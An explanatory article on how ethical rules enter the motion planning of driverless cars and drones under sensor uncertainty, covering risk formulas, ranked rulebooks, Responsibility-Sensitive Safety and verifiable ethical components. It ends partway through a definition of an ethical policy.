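# Machine ethics in driverless cars and drones: how ethical rules are built into planning when sensors are uncertain

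## How driverless cars and drones plan, and where ethics enters

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral requirements into machines that act without a person approving each action. In driverless cars and drones (uncrewed aircraft), software called the planner chooses how the vehicle moves. Several times a second, it generates many possible movements for the next few seconds, compares them and picks one. What the comparison rewards or forbids determines how close a car passes to a cyclist, how fast it approaches a van that could hide a child, and which streets a failing drone glides over. Moral principles can affect these choices only through the comparison, and the engineering problem is to write them into it when the sensor data are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

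### One planning cycle

A cycle begins with the sensors. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed by radio echo, and lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces. Detection software finds objects in these data and classifies each one, for example as a car, pedestrian or traffic cone. Tracking software links detections of the same object from one moment to the next to work out its speed and direction.

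The planner next predicts where other road users will be. The simplest methods use the laws of physics to extend a road user's present motion, but they are accurate for less than about a second (Geisslinger, 2024, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*). Over longer periods, neural networks trained on recorded traffic do better. The planner has to work with likely positions, and so accept some risk, because avoiding every position that other road users could physically reach would stop the car from moving. Within a few seconds, those positions would cover the whole road.

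The planner then generates candidate trajectories. A path is a line over the ground, and a trajectory adds times to it, so it fixes speed as well as position. One common method that Geisslinger describes starts from a reference line, such as the centre of the lane, and varies the sideways distance from that line, the target speed and the time allowed for reaching both. Nine distances, ten speeds and five durations would make 450 candidates. The planner discards those that fail a fixed condition, scores the rest and sends the best one to the controller, which turns it into steering, throttle and braking. The vehicle carries out only the first fraction of a second of the plan before new sensor data arrive and the planner starts again. This makes uncertainty easier to handle, since a car can slow a little now and decide whether to stop a moment later, when it has more information.

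A drone goes through the same cycle in three dimensions. Wind pushes it off course, and the people it endangers are mostly on the ground or in other aircraft. A car in trouble can often stop at the roadside, but a drone has to come down somewhere, so its minimal-risk manoeuvre (the fallback for when a vehicle cannot continue) can involve choosing whom to fly over.

The division into separate steps fits older systems better than the newest ones. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one neural network in the company's robotaxis fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, while another interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate layer of onboard software checks. Tesla and the British company Wayve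 describe their systems as closer to a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions, although Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate the difference.

Nobody writes down the whole comparison in a learned planner. Values enter through the choice of training examples, the score that training is designed to increase, and any checks on the output. Chloe Gros and colleagues at Utrecht University and the Dutch research institute TNO point out that even a network that learns purely from examples needs a goal function, a formula that ranks some results above others, and somebody has to choose that formula.

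### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that at dusk a car's sensors detect something pale and low at the edge of the lane, forty metres ahead. There may be nothing there. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* notes that automated emergency systems occasionally detect objects that don't exist and miss real ones. If the car brakes hard for every false detection, it risks being hit from behind, but if it ignores every faint signal, it will eventually kill someone.

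If the object does exist, it could be a plastic bag or a crouching child. This doubt about what kind of thing the object is, called class uncertainty, affects predictions of what the object will do next and how badly a collision would injure anyone. The object's position and speed are also uncertain, usually by a small amount, and so is the vehicle's own position on the map.

Doubt about intentions is harder to reduce. Sensors may locate a pedestrian at the kerb to the centimetre without showing whether she will step out, and she may not have decided yet. Sensors also cannot see into some areas, such as behind a parked van, so the planner has to allow for people who might be there. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) assigns a slightly higher probability of collision to trajectories near hidden areas, which can be a reason to slow down before anyone appears.

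A planner that accounts for these doubts acts on a belief, a probability distribution over what the sensors may be detecting. For the pale object, the belief might be 60% plastic bag, 25% reflection and 15% person. A cruder planner treats the most likely reading as fact, so its later calculations leave out the possible person. A belief's usefulness also depends on its calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match real frequencies. If the software is well calibrated, about 15 in 100 of the objects it gives a 15% chance of being a person will be people.

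### Risk, constraints and costs

Risk, in this field, is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, and the planner computes it separately for each person. For a candidate trajectory *u*, Geisslinger and colleagues write it as

R(u) = p(u) × H(u)

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how badly the person would be injured. Both depend on the trajectory: steering away mainly lowers *p*, and braking usually lowers both. They estimate harm from the few things a car can observe, namely the type of road user, a rough mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. How many people sit in an oncoming car, and whether they wear seat belts, stays unknown.

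A trajectory straight over the pale object has a 0.15 probability of hitting a person. If the harm in that case is 0.9, the risk is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. The cruder planner, which assumes the object is a plastic bag, calculates a risk of zero. The formula also makes a moral assumption, because it assigns the same risk to a 1% chance of death (harm 1) as to a certain scratch (harm 0.01).

Engineers have several ways of making a planner respond to such quantities. A hard constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be considered at all. If *d* is the gap between car and cyclist, a passing rule might read

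d(u) ≥ 1.5 m

and no saving of time can buy an exception. A cost function, by contrast, gives each candidate a number, and the planner picks the lowest. A simple one is

J(u) = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort

The weights *w* determine how much the planner will give up on one goal to gain on another. With any finite weight on risk, some amount of saved time will outweigh some amount of added danger, whether or not the engineers who set the weights thought of them as ethical.

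Uncertainty makes trouble for the hard constraint. The planner has only an estimate of where the cyclist is, so it cannot guarantee a gap of 1.5 metres. It can keep the probability of a smaller gap below a stated limit *δ*, and such a requirement is a chance constraint:

P(d(u) < 1.5 m) ≤ δ

Suppose the error in the measured gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A car that aims for exactly 1.5 metres then has a 50% chance of passing too close. To reduce that chance to 5%, it has to aim for about 1.83 metres, and for 0.1%, about 2.12 metres. The car has to aim for a larger gap if its sensors are less accurate or the limit on that chance is stricter.

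### The cyclist and the lorry

On a narrow road, giving one road user that wider berth leaves less room for another. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist, a vulnerable road user (a person in traffic without a vehicle body for protection), while moving towards the lorry increases the risk to the people in the car, since the lorry is much heavier. In the example below, the lorry is oncoming and the car has one passenger. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out the small risk to the lorry driver.

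| Per billion passes | Trajectory near the cyclist | Trajectory near the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 200 | 50 |
| Cyclist's risk (harm 0.6) | 120 | 30 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 20 | 100 |
| Passenger's risk (harm 0.8) | 16 | 80 |
| Sum of the two risks | 136 | 110 |

A planner that minimises the passenger's risk drives near the cyclist, while one that minimises the sum of the risks drives near the lorry and makes the passenger's risk five times as high. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has passed, which lowers both risks but takes a few seconds longer and might frustrate a driver behind. Whether the planner waits depends on how much weight it gives to delay. The choice is realistic, since a 2014 Google patent cited by Geisslinger and colleagues describes how a driverless car could position itself within its lane to reduce its own exposure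 to risk.

These differences are too small to notice on any one trip, but a fleet repeats them over many trips. According to Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo*, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of 2025. If a fleet met this scene once a mile over that distance, the invented figures would give 34 collisions with cyclists and about 3 with lorries on one trajectory, and 8 or 9 with cyclists and 17 with lorries on the other.

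### From trolley dilemmas to the ethics of risk

Public debate has mostly started with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on driverless cars put the car's software in the bystander's place, and the Moral Machine survey presented the public with similar dilemmas. Researchers moved away from this model because it leaves out most of what a planner deals with. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a planner works with probabilities rather than certain deaths, and chooses from a continuous range of trajectories rather than two options. They add that the story often omits how the danger arose, which may affect who should bear it. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, had already asked when a car should expose its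 passengers to a small risk to spare other people an equal or greater one. This question belongs to the ethics of risk, which concerns when people may expose themselves or others to danger. People may also answer differently when dilemmas involve risks instead of certain outcomes. In a study by Sebastian Krügel and a co-author that made this change, participants were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

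Some people in the industry reject the dilemma altogether. In August 2026 the French motoring site Caradisiac reported in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* that David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, regards the trolley problem as a myth. In his view, a driverless car must never get into such a situation, and its designers build it to stay out of one. This view has considerable merit. A car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see will face few dilemmas, and preventing crashes surely saves more lives than any rule for choosing between victims.

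It is too strong to say that driverless cars will never face a true dilemma. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) quotes, with some distaste, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that the company talks about "when", not "whether", its cars will be involved in fatal crashes. The rarity of dilemmas is also a weak reason to ignore them. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a true dilemma comes up once in 12 billion miles, about a thousand will occur each year.

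A better reply to Twohig doesn't depend on dilemmas. The car between the cyclist and the lorry distributes risk even if nobody gets hurt, and driving slowly enough to avoid dilemmas means deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, wrote in 2025 that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. His examples were whether to drive around a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane.

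Two families of moral theory differ on such choices. In duty-based ethics, an action must respect duties and rights, such as the duty not to harm a bystander, even when breaking the duty would lead to less harm overall. In outcome-based ethics, actions are judged by their results, so the right choice is the one with the least expected harm.

Duty-based and outcome-based rules can lead to different choices. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* uses a case in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the only way round it leads into oncoming traffic. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, discussed a version in which the cyclist has run a red light. In remarks quoted by Streetsblog USA, he gives a duty-based reason against swerving into a car that was obeying the law, which is that this harms "someone who is not part of the dilemma at hand". An outcome-based planner would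 compare the expected injuries, and might well swerve if the oncoming car's body would protect the people inside it. Gerdes doubts that anyone should presume those people would be harmed less, which is reasonable when seat belt use and passenger numbers are unknown. Streetsblog USA objects that a protected cycle lane would have removed the choice. That is true, but planners also have to work on streets without one.

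Engineers have turned these ideas into working planners in three main ways. Some write ranked rules, so that the vehicle breaks a less important rule only to keep a more important one. Others calculate the risk to each person and choose the trajectory that keeps the total risk low or distributes it fairly. A third group trains the planner on human driving or with rewards in simulation. Elluswamy, whose company took the third approach, said that "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI. The approaches differ in what happens when perception is wrong, where the values come from, and how much anyone can check before and after the vehicle is in use.

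## The case for ranked rules on the road

Some engineers want a car's ethics written as explicit rules, ranked by importance. People outside the company can then read the rules, argue about their order and compare them with what the car did. A cyclist, a judge or a transport minister can accept or reject a rule such as "keeping clear of cyclists comes before saving time". A weighted cost function is much harder for outsiders to assess. If a car passes cyclists too closely because an engineer set a weight to 0.7 instead of 0.9, hardly anyone could have spotted the mistake in advance.

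Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) set out the best-known version of this idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Working at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, they wanted to describe good driving precisely enough for the description to serve as regulation. In their view, priorities that concern safety and liability should come from national or global rules after a public debate, not from engineers, and each manufacturer can settle the rest. Researchers on uncrewed aircraft go further and use logical agents whose obedience to rules a computer can prove. The ScenicRules benchmark tests driving software against ranked rules.

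### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a priority order. Each rule is a function that gives a violation score to a complete outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it. A score of zero means the outcome complies with the rule.

The score matters most when the car has to break the rule. If every breach of the speed limit scores 1, a car that must exceed the limit gets the same score however long or fast it speeds. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying them by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still slows down as much as possible. They never treat an outcome as inadmissible, so the planner picks the least terrible option even when every option is terrible.

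The priority order is a pre-order, which means that one rule can outrank another, two rules can share a rank, or two rules can have no ranking between them. An outcome *x* is at least as good as an outcome *y* under this condition:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In words, *x* may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this gives a lexicographic order, in which a lower rule counts only when all higher rules are tied. Dictionaries order words the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

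Leaving some rules unranked lets a regulator set only the priorities it cares about. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle ahead. If the rulebook doesn't rank keeping a safe gap against staying in the lane, the manufacturer may choose whether the car squeezes past inside the lane or crosses the line.

An international rulebook might contain what all countries agree on, and each country's law could then refine it in three ways: by ranking two rules that had no ranking, by merging rules of equal rank into one score, or by adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that these operations preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook. A rule added higher up, however, can overturn preferences that the rules below it had settled.

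In 2019, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules. The team estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. This slightly weakens the argument that ranked rules are readable. The public can debate the order of a dozen groups, but few people will study the 200 scoring formulas that also affect what the car does.

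Even a short ranking can contain a serious moral choice. In one experiment, the nuTonomy team fed the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with limited braking, so it could not avoid hitting one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. The team then ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions caused by a third party, and the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

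Under the second rulebook, the car will crash at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. This can be defended with the duty-based argument that Gerdes gave against swerving into a driver who was obeying the law, but critics can object that it puts the company's liability ahead of people's safety. Supporters of ranked rules want such choices written down so that critics can find them.

### How planners compute with a ranking

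A planner can't reproduce a strict ranking by giving the top rule a very large weight, because any finite weight still allows trade-offs. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) cite a classical result that no single numerical score can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities.

One method is to give up the least important rules first. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that starts by looking for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest priority level and tries again, then the next level up, then both together, and so on. It keeps violations of the relaxed rules as small as it can. Each optimisation usually takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a trajectory requires a sequence of them, and the number of combinations of levels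 to relax doubles with each added level. The dozen groups that nuTonomy expected to need would produce up to 4,096 combinations.

One of their test scenes shows how the ranking itself can go wrong. A parked vehicle blocks part of the lane and someone has just got out of it. The planner stops the car behind the vehicle, because this breaks only the minimum-speed rule, which ranks lowest. Xiao and colleagues remark that this might not be desirable, so they relax the lane-keeping rule as well and the car drives round. But stopping was the right answer by their own ranking, because a strict ranking never lets a car break a higher rule to satisfy the lowest one, however long it has to wait.

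*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, gives the car a limited sensing range and lets it plan as it drives. A rule about pedestrians then takes effect only when the car has detected one, so even a top-ranked rule doesn't protect a pedestrian the car has missed.

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid searching through the combinations. Receding-horizon planning is another name for the usual cycle of constant replanning. For each of *N* rules, they compute a number *s* that is positive when the trajectory keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. They then add up a reward:

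R = Σ [ a^(N−i+1) × step(sᵢ) + sᵢ / N ], with a > 2

Here *i* is the rule's place in the ranking, and the step function is 1 if the trajectory keeps the rule and 0 if not. With three rules and *a* = 2.01, keeping the top rule earns 8.12 points, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. Keeping only the top rule earns more than keeping both of the others, which earns 6.05 in total. The last term separates trajectories that keep the same rules, and Veer and colleagues limit the size of *s* so that this term can't overturn the ranking.

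Veer and colleagues' planner first scores 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines the best one, which lets it produce about 7 to 10 plans a second on a powerful desktop computer. In simulation, a car approaching a stationary vehicle too fast to stop moved into the next lane if there was a gap, or onto the shoulder if another car occupied that lane. When the car was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped. They did not adjust any settings between these scenes.

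The drawback of this speed is that the reward depends mainly on whether a trajectory keeps a rule and much less on how badly it breaks it. If every trajectory leads to a crash, none earns the points for avoiding collisions, so the next rule determines the ranking. The exact formula then ranks a hard crash inside the lane above a gentle one across the line. A rulebook that scores collisions by energy would compare the severity of the crashes before considering the lane rule. Veer and colleagues also assume that the planner knows how everyone else will move, and leave uncertainty to future work.

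The older, preemptive method handles one rule at a time. It minimizes violations of the top rule, then minimizes violations of the second without increasing those of the first, and continues down the list. But practical solvers find good solutions near where they start and often miss better ones further away. A solver that considers only the top rule can therefore settle on a trajectory with no good options nearby for satisfying the lower rules. Lexicographic descent, the method of Penlington and colleagues, keeps all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights of the lower ones. This lets the lower rules influence the search early on, while the ranking takes effect as their weights approach zero.

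Penlington and colleagues compared the two methods on recorded traffic from Waymo. In 150 ordinary scenes, the methods tied in 117, and lexicographic descent violated each of the five rules less on average. The team also built 15 variants of a harder scene, in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The preemptive method stayed behind the jam in all 15, while lexicographic descent moved into the free lane in 14, and its result was better by the ranking in 13.

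In the harder scene, lexicographic descent violated the top rule, which covers collisions and clearance, by more on average than the preemptive method did (0.0038 against 0.000056). Most of that violation probably comes from one variant in which the other vehicle pushed the car onto the shoulder. Both figures are small, but a user who puts safety first might prefer the preemptive method, even though it gets stuck behind traffic. The guarantee is also limited, since the proof shows only that the search approaches points where small changes no longer improve the top rule, and these may not be the best points available.

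Researchers are still working on faster solvers, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

### Duties as constraints, and safe distances

A simpler design has only two levels. Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control*, connect duty-based ethics with constraints and outcome-based ethics with costs. The controller treats some duties as limits and weighs others against each other. Avoiding a collision might be a constraint and staying inside the lane markings a cost, so that the car can cross a line to get round an obstacle, as most human drivers would. The designer still has to decide which duties to treat as constraints and which as costs. A hard constraint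 gives no guidance when the car cannot meet it, so the designer still needs a violation score for those cases.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, usually shortened to RSS, turns a few duties into exact conditions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. Its central formula gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

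d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v*₁ and *v*₂. The formula applies to a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* during the reaction time *t* and then brakes at only *b*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

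Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the front car could brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance would be about 32 metres.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules that are mathematically proven to prevent collisions if certain assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof for cars driving one behind another, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, a level of rigor that few other parts of driving ethics have.

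The theorem holds only if its assumptions do, however. If the front car brakes harder than *B*, there can be a crash even when the rear car follows the rule. If the designers assume the most violent braking possible, the gap becomes so long that other drivers keep moving into it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that RSS promises zero accidents if all cars follow its rules, and that it is meant to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving. Where that line falls depends on what a society accepts, so the figure chosen partly reflects a social judgement about acceptable driving.

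IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers these assumptions. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) lists its title as "Assumptions for models in safety-related automated vehicle behavior". The standard sets out which aspects of other road users' behaviour a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not set the values, so two companies can both follow it and keep different distances.

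RSS also fits inside a rulebook. According to Censi and colleagues, the ranking that put the car's own fault above other people's fully captures RSS's idea of responsibility.

### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and an empty oncoming lane. The rulebook has four rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, keep at least 1.5 metres of clearance, do not cross the line, and make progress. The planner has three candidate trajectories and, for now, exact data on all positions. The figures are invented.

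| Rule | Squeeze past in the lane | Cross the line to overtake | Follow the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No collision | kept | kept | kept |
| 2. Clearance of 1.5 m | 0.3 m short | kept (2.0 m gap) | kept |
| 3. Do not cross the line | kept | 0.8 m over | kept |
| 4. Make progress | no delay | no delay | 20 s delay |

All three trajectories tie on the first rule. The second rule eliminates squeezing past and the third eliminates overtaking, so the car follows the cyclist. The planner never uses the 20 seconds. If the last two rules swap places, the planner compares the remaining two trajectories on progress first, and overtaking wins. Censi and colleagues saw a similar switch when they planned a path round a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the path crossed the lane boundary. With the order reversed, it stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

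Neither order matches what most people think about solid lines. The first makes the car follow the cyclist for an hour if necessary, while the second lets it cross the line to save one second. Traffic law often handles this with an exception. Britain's Highway Code, for example, allows drivers to cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A rulebook can include this exception by giving the crossing a violation score of zero under those conditions. With the original order, the car would then overtake a slow cyclist and stay behind a faster one. Supporters of ranked rules can fairly say that many apparent failures of a ranking come from carelessly written rules.

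### When the gap is uncertain

Better wording of the rules does not help with uncertain measurements. Suppose the error in the measured gap to the cyclist again follows a bell curve, this time with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres.

| Planned gap | Probability of less than 1.5 m | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | about 5% | 0.8 m |
| 2.2 m | about 1% | 1.0 m |
| 2.3 m | about 0.4% | 1.1 m |
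| 2.6 m | about 0.01% | 1.4 m |

An obvious way to extend the rulebook is to use these probabilities as the violation scores. Under a strict order, the planner then ranks a gap of 2.3 metres above one of 2.0, and 2.6 above 2.3, however far the car has to cross the line. Following at a good distance has an even lower probability, so the car never overtakes. Swapping the last two rules no longer changes anything, because lower rules count only when options tie on the higher ones, and probabilities that vary smoothly with the car's position almost never tie.

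Every movement carries some chance of a collision, so a planner that ranked minimising this chance above every other rule would strongly favour leaving the car parked, which is absurd.

The usual reply is to set a limit on each probability, as a chance constraint does. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, builds such limits into the ranking. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ, which turns the uncertain violation into one number, and a threshold γ. The planner then compares trajectories by how far they exceed the threshold:

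excess = max(ρ − γ, 0)

All trajectories below the threshold tie at zero, so the lower-ranked rules decide between them. With a 1% limit on the chance of breaking the clearance rule, any gap of about 2.2 metres or more is acceptable. If making progress ranks above not crossing the line, the car overtakes with a gap of about 2.2 metres, since a wider gap would take it further over the line for no benefit. If not crossing the line ranks higher, the car stays behind.

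The risk measure can be the average violation, the worst possible violation, or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, and each rule can have its own. A second paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), describes how to compute with these measures. At each level, an algorithm keeps all the options that meet the threshold and minimises the risk only if none do. It can stop at any time and give a limit on how far its choice might be from the best, provided the risks do not change too abruptly from one option to the next.

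A threshold also means that the planner gives no weight to extra safety below it. If the car could give the cyclist another 30 centimetres without doing worse on any other rule, the rules would not favour doing so. A designer could fix this by adding a lowest-ranked rule that rewards extra margin. This refinement leaves the order of the existing rules unchanged.

### What justifies the limit

The result now depends heavily on a number that somebody has to choose, as Wongpiromsarn's main example shows. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that one of them will step out whatever the car does. If the car slows down, others may think it is letting them cross, so gentle braking makes a collision more likely but less severe. The rules rank avoiding a collision first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and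 comfort below. Severity is the square of the speed at impact.

| Trajectory | Probability of a collision | Severity | Wins if, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | the limit on collisions is 0.1% |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | the planner considers only the worst case and accepts a severity of 200 |
| Brake hard and stop | 0 | none | the limit is below 0.1% and the lane rule is strict |
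| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | none | the limit is below 0.1% and the lane rule tolerates 1 m |

Each of the four trajectories is best under some setting, although the order of the rules never changes. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is universally best. Someone who reads only the ranking, with "no collisions" at the top, might not guess that it allows the car to pass the pedestrians at full speed.

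A 1% limit on the chance of passing too close applies to each pass, so the risk accumulates. A car that passes 100 cyclists, each time exactly at the limit and with independent errors, has a 63% chance of coming too close at least once. At the same rate, a fleet that makes a million passes a day would come too close about 10,000 times. This may be tolerable for a clearance rule, since most close passes injure nobody. The same rate of collisions would be unacceptable, so the limit must be much stricter where the possible harm is greater.

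A regulator could base the limit on human driving and allow cars to come too close no more often than careful drivers do. Researchers can measure that target, but it also copies human habits, and lawmakers introduced minimum passing distances partly because so many people drive too close to cyclists.

Another way is to compare the benefits of a stricter limit with its drawbacks. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% takes another 20 centimetres of the oncoming lane, and tightening it from 1% to 0.01% takes 40 more. At some point the extra danger from oncoming traffic, or the extra delay, outweighs the benefit. This is sensible, but it weighs risk to one person against risk or inconvenience to others, which a strict ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. People who prefer to calculate risks openly can reasonably ask why the planner shouldn't do the same weighing in each situation instead of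 relying on a fixed number.

The best defence of the limit is that it remains public and easy to understand. A parliament could write "no more than one pass in a hundred closer than 1.5 metres" into law, and an inspector could test it on the road, while a weight of 0.7 on clearance means little outside the software. The drawback is the abrupt cutoff. A trajectory with a 0.9% chance of a close pass counts as equal to one with almost no chance, but a trajectory at 1.1% ranks below both, whatever its other merits.

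The limit also depends on the car's estimate of its own errors. If the standard deviation is 0.4 metres rather than the estimated 0.3, a planned gap of 2.2 metres breaks the clearance rule about 4% of the time, but the planner still calculates 1%.

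## The case for provable rules on drones

Publishing a limit on close passes doesn't show whether the planner's code obeys it in every situation. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who began this work at the University of Liverpool, want proof. They put the ethical choice into a small logical component, separate from the software that handles perception and steering, and use a computer to check that every choice the component can make follows a stated policy.

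Their early work was on uncrewed aircraft, and the motive was certification, the process by which a regulator approves an aircraft for flight. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that regulators assume a human pilot will break the Rules of the Air, the traffic law of aviation, to save a life, but nobody can assume this of software. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a drone that is about to crash near a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. If the land behind the boundary is unpopulated, a good operator warns air traffic control and lets the drone cross, because obeying the geofence and crashing into a populated area would be much worse. A drone without an operator will do the same only if somebody has programmed it to put people's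 safety above the geofence, and a regulator will want evidence of that.

Keeping the ethical component separate makes it much easier to verify than the planner. In an emergency, the planner may have to search for a route that no engineer foresaw, and software that does this is hard to verify. The separate component can be a small program that only chooses between the routes the planner offers. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, add that engineers can then check the ethical reasoning without first determining how accurate the perception software is.

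### The consequence engine

One such component is the consequence engine, which simulates each available action, predicts what will happen to the machine and the people nearby, and removes all but the most ethical actions. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built one for small wheeled robots. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the experiment, in which one robot headed for a target while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save them by getting in their way, because they would then turn aside to avoid a collision. The design scores an outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but it may risk one if the simulation predicts that somebody will otherwise fall.

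With one "person" in danger, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The robot used the same ethical reasoning in all runs, but the results depended on noise, which "person" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

Winfield's robots chose actions by a weighted sum of safety and progress. For a version that a computer could check, Dennis and colleagues used a series of filters instead. The designer lists those affected in order of priority, such as humans before robots, and gives each outcome a severity. Starting with the first group on the list, *h*, the engine keeps an action *a* only if

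S(h, a) ≤ S(h, a′) for every other remaining action a′

where *S* is the total severity of the predicted outcomes for that group. It then filters the remaining actions for the next group. This is a lexicographic order like the one in a rulebook, except that it ranks those affected instead of ranking rules. Ordinary software then picks the remaining action that brings the robot closest to its goal.

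The team tested this engine by model checking, an exhaustive search of a program's possible runs. A model checker either confirms that a property holds in every run or returns a run that violates it. The team gave the engine four abstract actions and let each one have any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine selected an action it predicted would put a human in the hole only when it predicted the same for all the other actions.

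This does not prove that the people are safe. The team also checked a complete simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a robot, two people and a hole in the middle. They could not prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the second person. Using a probabilistic model checker, they calculated that this person had about a 72% chance of falling. Much of that risk came from the robot's first move. Before either person showed signs of danger, the robot went to a far corner because it was close to its goal.

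The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it can't avoid a move that is harmless in itself but leaves only bad options later. A drone with the same limit and a weak battery could keep flying over a city because each stretch of the flight looks acceptable, until no safe landing site remains within range.

### How Ethan chooses a plan

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues developed Ethan, a programming language for software agents that control uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, an Ethan agent uses plans that engineers have written in advance and verified against the Rules of the Air. The ethical reasoning starts only if no plan applies or the current plan isn't working. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles it might break. The agent carries out the plan that its policy ranks as most ethical. If that fails, it tries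 the best remaining plan.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define an ethical policy as

Pol = ⟨E, ≥⟩

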